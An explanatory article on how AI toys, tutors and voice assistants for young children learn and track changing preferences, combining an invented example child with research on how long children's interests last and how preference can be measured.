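# How AI toys, tutors and assistants should handle young children's changing preferences

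## The problem and the products it concerns

Talking toys, tutoring apps and voice assistants for young children choose topics, stories and levels of difficulty partly based on what each child has chosen or said before. This works when a child's tastes stay the same for long enough, but young children's tastes may change too quickly. A system that needs many sessions to work out what a child likes can identify a preference the child no longer has.

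Bea, an invented four-year-old, has a talking plush toy. On the first Monday of the month she asks it for three dinosaur stories in a row. On Wednesday the toy starts a story about a stegosaurus, but she says, "No dinosaurs," and wants a song instead. A week later she asks for dinosaurs again, unprompted, and hears two stories. In the fourth week a bin lorry stops outside the window, and for the next three sessions she only wants to talk about bin lorries. She turns down a dinosaur story twice. What should the toy have offered on each of those days, and what should it offer tomorrow?

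Whether a long history of a child's choices is worth having depends on how long the system takes to learn a preference and how long that preference lasts. A preference here means what the child would choose from the options available at a given moment. If learning takes a week and the preference lasts half a year, a long history is worth having. If learning takes longer than the preference lasts, the system will mostly offer the child things she used to like.

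Some made-up numbers show how easily the bad case arises. Suppose the toy offers Bea two topics each session, and she picks the one she likes better seven times in ten. The toy starts with even odds on whether she prefers dinosaurs or the other topic. Each dinosaur choice multiplies the odds in favour of dinosaurs by 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, and each choice of the other topic divides them by the same amount. 95% confidence requires odds of 19 to 1, which takes a lead of four choices, since a lead of three gives only about 13 to 1. The lead grows by 0.4 of a choice per session on average, and reaching four takes a little over nine sessions. At three sessions a week, the toy reaches its firm conclusion about dinosaurs after about three weeks, roughly when the bin lorry arrives.

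A toy can learn a child's preferences a little faster by using the dozens of remarks the child makes in a single session. But twenty remarks about dinosaurs on one Monday come from the same mood and the same run of stories, so they are much weaker evidence than twenty choices made on twenty different days. Asking a parent is faster still, though the parent's answer starts to go out of date from the first day the child uses the toy.

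### What the products adapt, and what they keep

Toys similar to Bea's are on sale. The makers of bondu, a plush toy for children aged four to eight, say in bondu's *FAQ* that it adapts to a child's age and interests, and that they store data so it can "learn and grow alongside your child". Dan Judkins, the company's product chief, said in GamesBeat's *AI toy startup raises $5.3 million to launch emotionally intelligent companion* that parents enter the child's name and interests at set-up, and that every conversation after that adds context about the child's preferences, style of play and stage of development.

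Topic and story are the most obvious things to adapt. For Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026), staff at the American non-profit tested bondu and two other toys, Grem and Miko 3, and described stories that include the child's name, interests or choices. Some products also vary the character (bondu sells extra "personas" by subscription) or match their tone to the child's mood. Tutors mostly adapt difficulty, moving to harder questions after a run of right answers, and may present the same sums in a favourite theme. Voice assistants can guess less by asking the child, and a product that asks every time has less need of a long history. According to Amazon's *About Stories with Alexa*, the assistant typically lets a child choose between making up a story and hearing one from a catalogue, and a child who makes one up can supply ideas for the plot and characters.

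AI toys can store extensive information about a child. In *Hacking An AI Children's Toy*, Thacker (2026) reported that he and a fellow security researcher got into bondu's administration console and found each child's name and birth date, the names of family members, the child's likes and dislikes, the parent's objectives for the child, the name the child had given the toy, and past conversations. Common Sense Media's list for AI toys in general also includes when and for how long a child plays, the emotional tone of the child's speech, and what makes the child engage or disengage. That last item matters most here because any estimate of what a child likes is based on it.

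Several makers advertise memory as a feature. The maker bondu lists recall of past conversations among its toy's benefits for ages five to seven. UW News' *Curiosity, frustration and antipathy* (2026) reports that Curio, which makes Grem, sells toys that remember conversations and personalise their responses. Curio's own article for parents, *The Truth About AI Toys and Emotional Attachment*, says that an AI toy picks up details about a child and remembers them. But Common Sense Media's testers found that some toys lost track of what someone had told them moments earlier.

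### How many children use them

In a survey that Common Sense Media published in January 2026, 49% of parents had bought an AI toy or were considering one, while 43% neither owned one nor intended to buy one (Robb and Mann, 2026, *AI in the Toy Box*). The polling firm SSRS surveyed 1,004 American parents of children aged eight or under between 1 and 8 December 2025, with a margin of error of 3.4 percentage points (SSRS, *How Parents View AI-Enabled Toys for Young Children*).

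The 49% is a poor measure of use. Klein (2026), in *‘Dangerous, Manipulative Tendencies’*, reports that 15% of parents had already bought a toy and another 10% definitely planned to, so about half of the 49% had no definite plan to buy one. Ownership was higher among parents of five- to eight-year-olds (19%) than among parents of younger children (12%), although Common Sense Media advises against these toys for anyone aged five or under. The question excluded general assistants such as Alexa and Siri. The closest separate figure for tutors and homework helpers is older. In a Common Sense Media poll of 1,578 parents, summarised in THE Journal's *Research* (2025), 29% said that their child aged eight or under had used AI for school-related learning.

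Newer figures measure different things. BSI's *Half of children have AI toys despite safety concerns* (2026), a British survey of 1,000 parents, found that half had bought their child an AI toy or learning device and 38% had bought two or more. The survey covered children up to 16 and counted tablets, so it does not show a rise from 15%. Huxiu's *AI，正在替你“养”孩子* (2026) reports that China's industry ministry put the country's AI toy market at 29 billion yuan in 2025. The American market may soon change. On 10 September 2026 California's governor approved the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 867* (2026), which halts for four years the manufacture and sale of chatbot toys for under-16s, according to the Office of Senator Steve Padilla's *First-In-Nation AI Toy Moratorium Moves to Governor’s Desk*.

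The January survey also asked what parents want, and the answers conflict with how the toys work. Helping the child learn was extremely or very important to 70%. Only 19% would even somewhat like the toy to be a companion (the risk assessment gives 22% for the same poll), and 56% did not want that. Most (83%) were concerned about the collection of personal information, and 42% wanted the toy to save nothing. A toy that saves nothing cannot carry a child's preference over from one session to the next. Another 27% would accept storage if they could view and delete the data, and 19% only if the data stayed on the device.

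### How the adapting works

A recommender system scores each story or game in a catalogue, usually by estimating how likely the user is to choose or finish it, and recommends the items with the highest scores. It then records what the user did and adjusts the scores. It has almost no data on a new child, so it starts with the group average, the preference it estimates from similar children. As the child makes more choices, the system gives them more weight.

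A language model, the technology behind chatbots, composes a reply piece by piece instead of choosing one from a catalogue. At each step it predicts what is likely to come next from the text so far. In the usual design, the model keeps nothing about Bea between sessions. It can seem to remember her because, when replying to a returning user, it uses conversational memory, which is stored facts or past dialogue. Thacker saw this at bondu, whose servers put the child's profile and earlier conversations into the prompt, the text the model responds to.

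A single product can use both methods, and they fail in different ways when a child's preferences change. After a child says "No dinosaurs", a recommender lowers the dinosaur score a little, and a few more refusals lower it a lot. A memory stores sentences, so "Bea loves dinosaurs" goes into the prompt in week four with the same wording as in week one, unless a designer has given it a way to expire. The model will then quite likely bring up dinosaurs. Alternatively, the software may replace that sentence on the first Wednesday with "Bea doesn't like dinosaurs", which is wrong within a week.

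Deleting old conversations only partly helps. Curio says it keeps transcripts for 90 days for quality and safety checks, and the free version of bondu's toy includes the last 30 days of conversation history. Either period is long enough to include both Bea's last mention of bin lorries and her first dinosaur story. A product can also keep a one-line fact about a child after deleting the conversation it came from.

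### Preference, interest and need

A preference applies to a particular moment and set of options. On the first Wednesday, the toy observed only that Bea preferred a song to a stegosaurus. An interest is a lasting attraction to a topic or activity. Psychologists call it situational when the surroundings trigger it and individual when the child returns to it unprompted. Bea's interest in bin lorries was situational at first, triggered by a real lorry at the window. If she still asks about them on days when no lorry comes, the interest is becoming individual. By the same reasoning, her request for dinosaurs in the second week is better evidence of an interest than the three stories on Monday, each of which may have led to the next.

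A need is something that serves a child's welfare or learning whether or not she would choose it, such as sleep at half past seven or practice at counting. A record of her choices provides good evidence about her preferences, weaker evidence about her interests, and almost none about her needs.

Some toys still offer parents reports on their child's interests, and Common Sense Media uses dinosaurs to show why these reports mislead. A child who asks a toy many dinosaur questions may be in a dinosaur phase, may have learned that this toy answers dinosaur questions well, or may be testing what the toy can answer. The last possibility deserves more weight than it may seem to. UW News reports that when University of Washington researchers gave three Curio toys to eight children aged 6 to 11, the children began by asking the toys their names and testing how they worked. Most of these children were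 probably years older than Bea, but if four-year-olds do the same, the first sessions, which a toy uses to build its initial profile of a child, partly record the child testing the toy.

### Three explanations for one refusal

In the toy's log the first Wednesday is a single line: offered dinosaurs, refused. At least three different things could have produced it.

Bea may have been tired, or had a song from nursery in her head. Choice noise is variation in a child's choices that does not reflect any change in what the child likes. The toy should respond to it by playing the song, leaving its record of her preferences unchanged, and offering dinosaurs another day. Errors by the machine look much the same in a log. A Common Sense Media tester told Miko 3 that their favourite song was "Houdini" by Eminem, and the toy played "Mary Had a Little Lamb", then resumed it each time the tester pressed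 stop. Software that counts plays as evidence of preference would have recorded that the tester liked nursery rhymes. Such errors are a concern at Bea's age. CHIA's *New Report Calls for AI Toy Safety Standards* (2026) reports that a Cambridge study of under-fives found that AI toys can misunderstand children.

She may instead have heard enough about dinosaurs for now. Satiation is a loss of appeal that comes from recent exposure and fades after a break. Three stories on Monday might cause this, particularly if her father also read her a dinosaur book on Tuesday night, which the toy can't detect. The toy should stop offering dinosaurs for a few days, keep the record that she likes them, and then bring them back. A simple recommender would instead raise the dinosaur score because of Monday's three choices, just as the appeal drops, and offer her more dinosaur stories.

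The remaining possibility is preference drift, a lasting change in what a child likes. Nothing on the first Wednesday rules it out, and by week four it looks plausible. If Bea has lost interest in dinosaurs, relying on the old record now makes the toy worse at choosing topics for her. It should stop starting with dinosaurs, talk about bin lorries instead, and keep trying other topics, because her interest in bin lorries may not last either.

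Confusing these explanations causes problems either way. If the toy mistakes a tired evening for drift, it will stop mentioning dinosaurs until Bea asks for them, which a four-year-old may not think to do. It could also put real drift down to tiredness and keep talking about stegosauruses throughout her bin lorry phase.

Timing helps to separate choice noise, satiation and drift. Noise should come and go regardless of what Bea has heard lately, while satiation should follow heavy exposure and lift after a break. A break does not reverse drift. Bea's return to dinosaurs in the second week therefore counts against drift, though it fits both noise and satiation. Her two refusals and three sessions about lorries in the fourth week don't establish drift either, since they could reflect a short craze while she still likes dinosaurs. The toy also had to respond on the first Wednesday, without any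 of the later evidence. It has to wait to find out whether a break restores her interest, and her preferences can drift in the meantime.

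## How fast young children's preferences change

The odds that Bea has dropped dinosaurs for good by the fourth week depend on how long four-year-olds usually stay with a topic. Researchers who repeatedly asked parents the same questions over months or years have found that many young children keep a favourite topic for about a year. They have learned much less about day-to-day changes, which are the hardest for Bea's toy to handle.

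### Following four-year-olds for two years

The most detailed evidence comes from *The development of conceptual interests in young children* (Alexander, Johnson and colleagues, 2008), a study of families in the American Midwest. The researchers recruited 215 children aged between four and four and a half, and questioned their parents every two months for two years, 13 times in all. They asked what the child did in free play, which books and programmes the child liked, and whether the child tended to keep the same interest for an extended period, such as a month, or changed interests often. When a parent said the child kept the same interest, the researchers asked what it was.

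For the 204 children with at least ten completed interviews, the interest that came up most often lasted 11 months on average. Parents named about four interests per child over the two years, though 7% of the children had only one and 5% had eight or more. Twenty-one percent had a focused interest at every interview, and 6% almost never had one.

The average child's leading interest in this study lasted eleven months, far longer than the three weeks or so that Bea's toy needs to reach a firm conclusion. The child's other interests were much shorter. Parents reported a focused interest at about nine of the 13 interviews. The leading interest takes up five or six of those, which leaves three or four for the other three interests, or about one interview each. These interests had usually gone within a few months, though they lasted somewhat longer if parents often named two interests at once.

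Interviews two months apart also miss short crazes. A craze that lasts a week has about a one-in-nine chance of being under way on the day of an interview, and even then a parent might not count it as an interest. Bea's three sessions about bin lorries would probably not have been recorded. The study also underestimated how long some interests lasted, because they had begun before the first interview or went on after the last.

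Alexander and colleagues focused mainly on conceptual interests, topics that a child collects facts about, such as dinosaurs, horses or aeroplanes. Half of the children (103) had one at some point. For 45 of them it came up at only one or two interviews, while 40 kept one for at least a year. When a child becomes interested in dinosaurs, a toy therefore has little basis for predicting how long the interest will last.

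*Factors associated with the early emergence of intense interests within conceptual domains* (Johnson, Alexander and colleagues, 2004) covers the first four months of the same project, during which 42 of 211 children had the same conceptual interest at all three interviews. The topic was dinosaurs for 43% of them and cars, trucks or construction vehicles for 22%, so Bea's tastes are ordinary. When researchers visited these children at home and asked them to list as many kinds of dinosaur, train or horse as they could, the children named about 11 on average and gave about four facts for each. A parent may exaggerate a child's interest, but a four-year-old is unlikely to know that much about dinosaurs without being interested in them.

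Johnson and colleagues write that parents were asked about interests that lasted more than a week, but the 2008 paper gives a month. If parents had a week in mind, some of the "focused" interests may have been quite short.

### After children start school

Conceptual interests became less common in the second year of the study, as the children reached school age. Of the 11 kinds of interest tracked, which included pretend play, crafts and sport, this was the only one to decline significantly. The share of interviews at which parents reported a conceptual interest fell by only four percentage points. Starting school may explain the drop, but so may getting older, and the study had no comparison group of children the same age who stayed at home.

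In *Longitudinal Analysis of the Relations Between Opportunities to Learn About Science*, Alexander, Johnson and Kelley (2012) followed 192 of the children to age seven. This time they tracked science interests, a broad group that included dinosaurs, horses, rocks, space, cars and computers. Parents of boys reported a science interest at 47% of interviews in the first year, 36% in the second and 27% in the third. For girls, the figure started at 16% and did not fall significantly.

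Although average science interest fell, the children's ranking changed much less. Those with the most interest one year tended to have the most the next year too. The path coefficients, which measure how strongly one year's score predicts the next when other variables are held constant, ranged from 0.67 to 0.81, where 0 would mean no prediction. These figures count against some psychologists' earlier claim that interests are very unstable before the age of 12.

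A group average from four-year-old boys will overstate how much six-year-old boys want to hear about dinosaurs, so any average a designer uses has to change with age. A child who is unusually keen on such topics at four will probably still be keener than other children at six, but this applies only to the broad group of topics. A boy who moved from dinosaurs to cars to space would count as perfectly stable in this study, even though a toy that still offered him dinosaurs would have missed both changes.

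### Toddlers and their intense interests

DeLoache, Simcock and Macari (2007), in *Planes, trains, automobiles--and tea sets*, surveyed and interviewed 177 parents of children aged 11 months to six years and found that nearly a third of the children had an "extremely intense interest" in some category of objects or activities. According to a summary of the results by Arnott, McConachie and colleagues in *The frequency of restricted and repetitive behaviors in a community sample*, these interests began at 18 months on average, and 90% had appeared by the age of two. They lasted between six months and three years. Three-quarters of the children who had one were boys.

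The range of six months to three years can mislead because long duration was part of the definition. According to Live Science's *Trains, Dolls and Dinosaurs*, the researchers looked for relatively long-lasting fascinations that a child pursued almost everywhere and that people outside the immediate family noticed. The figures show how long an exceptional interest can last, but they give no average for the many things a toddler likes for a week. About two-thirds of the children had no interest this strong.

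C-VILLE Weekly's *A kid's obsession* quotes the case of a boy whose interest lasted two years while its object changed. At about 18 months, he began insisting, at least ten times a day, that his parents lift him up to see the kitchen blender. At around two and a half, when the interest peaked, it spread to food processors, mixers, toasters and coffee makers. Software that counted only his requests for blenders could have recorded a decline just as the interest was growing.

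Most toddlers have several interests at once. For *Cataloguing and characterizing interests in typically developing toddlers*, Burrows, Bodfish and colleagues (2021) interviewed parents when their children were 18 and 24 months old. The study was mainly about autism, but it included a comparison group of toddlers with no close family history of it. Parents in that group named about three interests at each age. On average, the child's strongest interest had begun about six months before the 18-month interview and about nine months before the 24-month interview.

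Going by those dates, some toddlers also probably acquired a new strongest interest between the two interviews. The average age at which the strongest interest began rose from about 12 months in the first interview to nearly 16 in the second, but it would have stayed the same if every toddler had kept the same interest. Parents may also have misremembered, and Burrows and colleagues did not check whether a parent would give the same answers if asked again a few days later.

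### What parents notice and what pupils show

Nearly all of this evidence comes from parents. Johnson and colleagues did not ask the children because they thought four-year-olds would be less likely to talk about favourite toys to a near-stranger in a laboratory, and would have trouble judging whether their own interests were stable. But a parent may give similar answers twice because their opinion of the child hasn't changed, even if the child's interests have.

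Madhavan and Mani (2025), in *Children's individual interests are sustained across development and predict later vocabulary development*, compared parents' answers with a measurement taken from the children. They tested 67 German-speaking toddlers at about 18 months and again at about 24 months. Parents rated their child's interest in animals, body parts, clothing, food, furniture and vehicles, based on how curious the child was about each, how much they enjoyed it, how many questions they asked and how much time they spent on it. In the laboratory, each toddler looked at 24 pictures, four from each category. Each picture appeared scrambled for two seconds and then clear for four, while a voice named the object. Pupils widen when a person is aroused, so the researchers used the widening from the scrambled picture to the clear one as a sign of interest.

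Parents' ratings at 18 months predicted their ratings at 24 months, even after the researchers allowed for how many words the child knew in each category. The pupil measure at 18 months predicted neither the pupil measure nor the parents' ratings at 24 months.

Madhavan and Mani's pupil measure is weak evidence that toddlers' tastes are fleeting and that parents miss this. They consider that it may pick up a momentary interest in a picture, but they also doubt that it measures interest at all, since it agrees with none of their other measures. With only four pictures per category, ordinary variation between pictures could also hide a real link between the measures. The parents' ratings are better evidence for lasting tastes, but only for categories as broad as animals or vehicles. A toddler could go from cows to penguins to dinosaurs without lowering the rating for animals.

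The dinosaur lists from the home visits provide some independent support for what parents say. Madhavan and Mani also found in earlier work that two-year-olds and their caregivers were more attentive when they shared a book on something the parent had said the child liked. But parents' ideas about what suits boys and girls may influence which interests they report, and parents cannot report what a child plays with only at nursery.

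The families in the long Midwestern study were also unusual. Most were white, many of the parents had degrees, and all had volunteered for years of interviews. Much less is known about other families. Pattison and Dierking (2018) followed seven low-income mothers and their four-year-old daughters for five months, and noted that researchers had only speculated about how science interests develop at that age. The Midwestern families joined in 1999 and 2000, before children had tablets or toys that could hold a conversation. Children's interests may change faster now, or they may last longer because a toy can always supply another dinosaur fact.

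### Drift and noise in monthly rankings

Asking people to choose between real items, month after month, measures preference more directly. Butler and Graff (2021), in *Stability of Preference and Reinforcing Efficacy of Edible, Leisure, and Social Attention*, did this for a year with four people with developmental disabilities. They offered items in pairs and ranked them by how often the person chose each one, with separate rankings for food, leisure items and kinds of social attention.

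The researchers used Spearman's rank correlation to measure how much a ranking had changed. It equals 1 when two rankings are in the same order and is around 0 when they are unrelated. The average correlation from one month to the next was 0.79 for food, 0.66 for leisure items and 0.50 for social attention. Between the first assessment and the last, 12 months later, it was 0.63 for food, 0.19 for leisure items and 0.33 for social attention.

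These figures help separate preference drift from choice noise. If all the change were steady drift, with each month's ranking developing from the previous month's without reverting, the correlation would shrink by the same factor every month (exactly for scores, approximately for ranks). For food, it would be 0.79 after one month, 0.79 × 0.79 = 0.62 after two, and 0.79¹², or about 0.06, after twelve. The observed twelve-month correlation was 0.63, about ten times as high. For leisure items, the twelve-month correlation would be 0.66¹², or about 0.007, but the observed figure was 0.19.

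So most of the month-to-month change in the food rankings is better explained by noise than by drift. On this explanation, children's underlying preferences change slowly, and each month's rankings also contain different noise. The noise lowers the correlation between any two months by about the same amount, however far apart they are. Only the change in underlying preferences builds up over time.

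The expected correlation after *k* months is *s* × *c*ᵏ, where *s* is the share of the differences in a month's ranking that comes from the core, and *c* is the fraction of the core's correlation with its earlier self that remains after each month. The two observed figures for each kind of item are enough to calculate *s* and *c*.

| Kind of item | After 1 month | After 12 months | After 12 months if all change were steady drift | Share from the core (*s*) | Monthly factor for the core (*c*) |
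|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.81 | 0.98 |
| Leisure items | 0.66 | 0.19 | 0.007 | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| Social attention | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.0002 | 0.52 | 0.96 |

Leisure items and social attention swap places between the two observed columns. Preferences for social attention looked the least stable from month to month, but under this model nearly half of the variation was noise and the core changed slowly. Preferences for leisure items were less noisy, but their core changed fastest, and its correlation with its earlier value would halve in about six months. A system that only compared this month's choices with last month's would rate leisure preferences as the more stable of the two, although they are less stable over a year. Stories and topics are probably closer to leisure items than to food.

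Four people are far too few to estimate any of these numbers precisely. If one person's leisure correlation had been 0.6 instead of –0.2, the average would have risen by 0.2, enough to put leisure items ahead of social attention after a year. The 12-month figure is especially uncertain because it compares only two assessments per person, while the monthly figure averages over many. The model has two unknowns and only two figures to match, so it was bound to fit perfectly. Its "noise" includes anything that fades within a month, such as satiation and short crazes, as well as random variation.

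The contrast between food and leisure items is better supported, because earlier studies described in *Evaluating the stability of preference over time in individuals with autism* found it too. For 22 adults with intellectual disabilities, the median correlation for leisure items was 0.11 after 12 to 20 months. For eight people with autism, the average correlation for food was 0.66 over six months and 0.46 over twelve. None of these groups can stand in for typical four-year-olds, but the method still applies. To tell drift from noise, a designer should compare a child's choices at both short and long intervals and see whether the correlation keeps falling.

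### How a passing interest becomes a lasting one

Parents' reports of year-long interests and Bea's three-session craze may be different stages of the same process. In 2006 the psychologists Suzanne Hidi and Ann Renninger proposed a four-phase model of how interest develops, which Madhavan and Mani apply to young children. The model divides situational interest and individual interest into two phases each. A *triggered situational interest*, like Bea's when the bin lorry stopped outside, becomes a *maintained situational interest* if the child stays with it after the first surprise, as Bea did for three sessions.

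In an *emerging individual interest*, the child returns to the topic unprompted and learns more each time. A *well-developed individual interest* adds extensive knowledge and stronger enjoyment. According to *The quality of caregiver–child interaction*, a child at this stage also prefers the object of her interest to others when she has a choice.

That last point limits what a toy can learn from a child's choices alone. A child may often choose a song or a joke over an interest that is still emerging, so a refusal is poor evidence that the interest has gone.

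The model puts the phases in order but gives no durations for them, and many interests never develop past the triggered phase. Psychologists also disagree about whether young children reach the later phases. Alexander and colleagues describe one view that individual interests are not well established until shortly before adolescence, and another, Renninger's, that they can appear in early childhood. Alexander and colleagues' results support Renninger's view, at least for the 40 children who kept up a conceptual interest for a year or more. For most topics, though, designers should expect preschoolers' interests to be less settled.

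### Why interests change

Exposure starts some interests, but parents often can't identify the trigger. Live Science reports that in the study of extremely intense interests, only 22% of parents remembered one, such as a gift of a dinosaur book and toys. Withholding something can also make it more attractive. In *Psychological Reactance and the Dynamics of Preference in Children* (2023), all three participants came to prefer items that researchers had repeatedly shown them and then taken away.

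Parents tend to support an interest once a child has it. In the follow-up to age seven, Alexander and colleagues found that children with more science interest one year had more science books, programmes and outings the next, and that this pattern was stronger for girls. They did not find that more opportunities one year predicted more interest the next. But a yearly comparison would miss a museum trip that set off a craze the same afternoon, and the study was correlational, so it cannot establish cause.

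Johnson and colleagues found that children with more free play were more likely to keep a conceptual interest over four months, but only in families that highly valued talking together. Their explanation is that preschoolers depend on other people for facts. A child who loves dinosaurs but cannot read needs someone to answer questions about them.

Alexander and colleagues think this may be why such interests decline around the start of school. A teacher with a full class and a set curriculum has little time for one child's questions about frogs. School also brings new interests and leaves less free time for old ones. Classmates may not care about dinosaurs, and a child who wants friends may keep quiet about them. That child would still be interested, and might talk about dinosaurs to a toy at home long after they had stopped mentioning them at school. The researchers did not test any of these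 explanations.

Children's abilities also change, which alters what they can be interested in. When Arnott and colleagues asked the mothers of 139 babies aged 15 months about repetitive behaviour, they mostly reported movements, such as fiddling with toys or pacing about. In earlier research with two-year-olds, the most common repetitive behaviour was preoccupation with particular interests. Later, a child who learns to read can follow a topic without waiting for an adult. Changes like these are drift, so designers have no reason to expect the old pattern to return.

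### What a system could learn at each timescale

Young children's leading interests can last, but many of their smaller ones are probably fleeting. Evidence is scarcest for the shortest periods, over which a toy has to make most of its decisions.

| Timescale | What tends to change | Evidence | What a system could learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| One session to a few days | Mood, tiredness and satiation | No day-by-day measurements in these studies | What to offer next, but very little about lasting likes |
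| One to eight weeks | Short crazes begin and end | Monthly correlations of 0.79 for food, 0.66 for leisure items and 0.50 for social attention in four people with developmental disabilities (Butler and Graff); two-monthly interviews miss most crazes | That a topic is current, if the child raises it on several separate days |
| Two to six months | Many smaller interests end, while leading ones often continue | 42 of 211 four-year-olds kept one conceptual interest for four months (Johnson and colleagues); parents' ratings of broad categories at 18 months predicted those at 24 months (Madhavan and Mani) | Which topic is the child's leading interest, and which broad categories she likes |
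| About a year | Many leading interests end | Average of 11 months for the most-mentioned interest (Alexander and colleagues); correlation of 0.19 for leisure items (Butler and Graff) | Whether an old favourite still appeals, if the system offers it again from time to time |
| Two to three years | Conceptual interests become less common, but the keenest children tend to stay the keenest | Science interests from age four to seven (Alexander and colleagues) | A broad leaning, such as towards science topics, and how the group average should change with age |

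## Reading a child's preference from choices, words and parents

A toy can record what a child picks, how long she stays with it, what she says she likes and what she asks for again. It can also ask her parents. Very young children often choose differently when someone offers them the same two things again a moment later, so a single choice may be unreliable evidence of what they prefer. Choices still seem the most direct evidence, because a child who picks a song over a dinosaur story gives up the story.

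### When a child chooses twice

Nighbor, Kohn and colleagues (2017), in *Stability of infants' preference for prosocial others*, showed 20 infants aged 5 to 16 months a puppet show in which one elephant helped a duck lift the lid of a box and another slammed it shut. An experimenter then held out both elephants five times, varying the side each was on, and asked each time which one the infant would like to play with. Earlier researchers had asked once and concluded that infants prefer helpful characters. Thirteen infants chose the helper first, but only five of those 13 chose it again on the second try, which is no better than chance, and none chose it all five times.

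Nine of the 20 infants chose the same side at least four times out of five, which is weak evidence that many may have been choosing by side. Chance alone would give seven or eight such infants, since five coin tosses produce at least four matching results 37.5% of the time. Cruz-Khalili, Bettencourt and colleagues (2019) found more side bias in *Use of Repeated Within-Subject Measures to Assess Infants' Preference for Similar Others*, where a majority of 44 infants aged 8 to 15 months kept to one side.

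Cruz-Khalili and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which 48 toddlers, 16 months old on average, chose four times between two bowls of cereal that differed only in colour. Fourteen (29%) took the same colour every time, and another 14 split their choices evenly. If all the children had chosen at random, about six (12.5%) would be expected to take the same colour every time and 18 (37.5%) to split evenly. More than twice as many children as expected were consistent, so some of them were probably not choosing at random. But they may not have cared about the colour. Nighbor and colleagues point out that the researchers didn't mention swapping the bowls' positions. If the bowls stayed put, a child who always reached to the right would seem to prefer the colour on that side.

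All these children were much younger than Bea, and the options they were given differed little. A four-year-old choosing between dinosaurs and a song has more reason to prefer one. But a designer who wants to know whether her choice reflects a preference should still swap the positions of the options and ask again.

### The last thing the toy said

When a toy says the options aloud instead of showing them side by side, their order can influence a toddler's answer. In *Cake or broccoli?*, Sumner, DeAngelis and colleagues (2019) asked 24 children aged about two to make choices for a toy bear, such as whether it should take a lunchbox or a backpack to school. Later they asked each question again with the options reversed. Children who answered aloud named the last option 85% of the time. When children didn't answer aloud, the researcher held up pictures, and those who pointed chose the last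 option only 52% of the time. Sumner and colleagues suspect that toddlers name the last option because it is the one they can still remember when they speak.

The bias towards the last option was less common at three and four. Fourteen of 24 children that age showed it when they chose between made-up names for toys, compared with 22 of the 24 two-year-olds, and longer names made it stronger. In transcripts of parents' either/or questions, two-year-olds favoured the last option but three- and four-year-olds did not. Bea can probably answer "dinosaurs or a song?" reliably, but her choice between two long, unfamiliar dinosaur names would be less reliable. Children may also take more care when they choose for themselves than when they choose for a bear.

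A toy can guard against this by repeating a question on another day with the options reversed. A two-year-old with no preference who names the last option 85% of the time will contradict herself in about three out of four such pairs. When her answers conflict, the toy should record her preference as unknown.

### How behaviour analysts rank a child's favourites

Behaviour analysts often need to find out what a child with little speech will work for, so they have developed careful ways of measuring preference. *Food Selectivity in Children with Autism* describes the main formats. In a paired-choice assessment, which Butler and Graff used for their monthly rankings, the analyst pairs every item with every other. Six items make 15 pairs and eight make 28.

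The alternative is to put out all the items at once. The child takes one, the analyst leaves it out of the next array, and they continue until nothing is left. This "without replacement" format ranks eight items with only seven decisions. *An Evaluation of Preference Stability Within MSWO Preference Assessments* (Melanson, 2021) describes a version in which the child played with each chosen toy for 30 seconds or ate the chosen snack. After every choice, the experimenter shifted the remaining items so that none kept its position.

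Early assessments offered one item at a time and recorded whether the child approached it. According to *Assessing Preferences for Animals in Children with Autism*, having children choose between items better predicted what they would work for. A talking toy uses the older, less predictive method when it suggests a dinosaur story and records whether the child accepts.

Paired choices probably give steadier rankings than the without-replacement format, though the evidence is thin. Melanson analysed five rounds of the without-replacement format with 13 autistic children aged two to five. For ten of them (77%), rankings in successive rounds correlated at 0.6 or higher in at least three of the four comparisons. Melanson also summarises an earlier study in which 21 children in an intensive behavioural programme made paired choices on ten consecutive days. The average correlation exceeded 0.58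 for 16 of them (76%). The percentages are similar, but the paired rankings were collected over ten days and the without-replacement rankings in one sitting.

These were different children choosing between different things, so the comparison is rough. But *Toward Maximizing Assessment Efficiency* includes one child who tried both formats with the same six items. Two rounds without replacement produced no clear ranking, while 30 paired choices produced one. That may be only because the paired assessment collected more than twice as many choices.

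The ten-day result is somewhat reassuring for toy designers, since most of those children kept roughly the same favourites from day to day. But an average can hide satiation. Melanson notes that if a child picks an item early in the first rounds, then later in each round as she tires of it, the item may end up with a middling score that doesn't reflect her preference at any point.

A forced choice also can't reveal that a child wants neither option. *Generality of a Paired-Stimulus Preference Assessment*, which ranked kinds of social interaction such as a high-five, dealt with this by including a blank card that led to no interaction. The spoken equivalent is "dinosaurs, a song, or nothing just now?"

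### Fifteen choices

Suppose Bea prefers dinosaurs to songs, and picks them 70% of the time when the toy offers both. If the toy goes by her first choice, it will be right 70% of the time. If it goes by the majority of three choices, it will be right when she picks dinosaurs two or three times, and the probability of that is 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3, or about 78%. Five choices give 84%, and it takes 15 to reach 95%.

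The toy described at the start makes the same assumption about Bea, but it needed only a little over nine sessions on average because it could stop as soon as one topic was four choices ahead. A designer who fixes the number of choices in advance has to allow for unlucky runs.

| How often the child picks her favourite | Choices needed for the majority to be right 95% of the time | Time needed at three choices a week |
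|---|---|---|
| 60% | About 65 | 5 months |
| 70% | 15 | 5 weeks |
| 80% | 7 | Just over 2 weeks |
| 90% | 3 | 1 week |

Five weeks is about a tenth of the 11 months that a four-year-old's leading interest lasts on average, so a toy has time to detect it. If an interest lasts three months, detecting it takes more than a third of that time. A week-long craze gives the toy only three choices to learn from. Strong preferences are much quicker to detect than weak ones, but a parent could have named the strong ones on the first day.

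The toy could ask five times a session and collect its 15 choices within a week, but they would be weaker evidence than 15 choices from separate days. Those 15 choices also compare only two topics. Eight topics make 28 pairs, and 15 choices for each pair would be 420 choices, which would take well over two years at three a week. A sensible system would need fewer, because each choice involving dinosaurs also helps rank them against the other topics. It still couldn't reach 95% confidence in the whole ranking before some of Bea's tastes had changed.

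### Time, statements, requests and parents

A toy could learn faster by combining choices with other signals, provided they measured the same thing. Madhavan, Malem and colleagues (2024) compared four measures in *An examination of measures of young children's interest in natural object categories*: how long children looked at pictures from several categories, how much their pupils widened, which of two categories they chose stickers from, and how parents rated their interest. They found no significant association between any of the four. Either the measures are too unreliable for a link to show, or they capture different parts of interest. In both cases, averaging them into one "interest score" may not make a toy's estimate more accurate.

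Looking time did correlate with how many words in a category the parents said the child knew, so children may simply look longer at what they recognise. The time a child spends with a toy also depends on how long the story is and whether there is anything better to do. Time spent is better evidence of preference when the child could easily have stopped and had something else to do.

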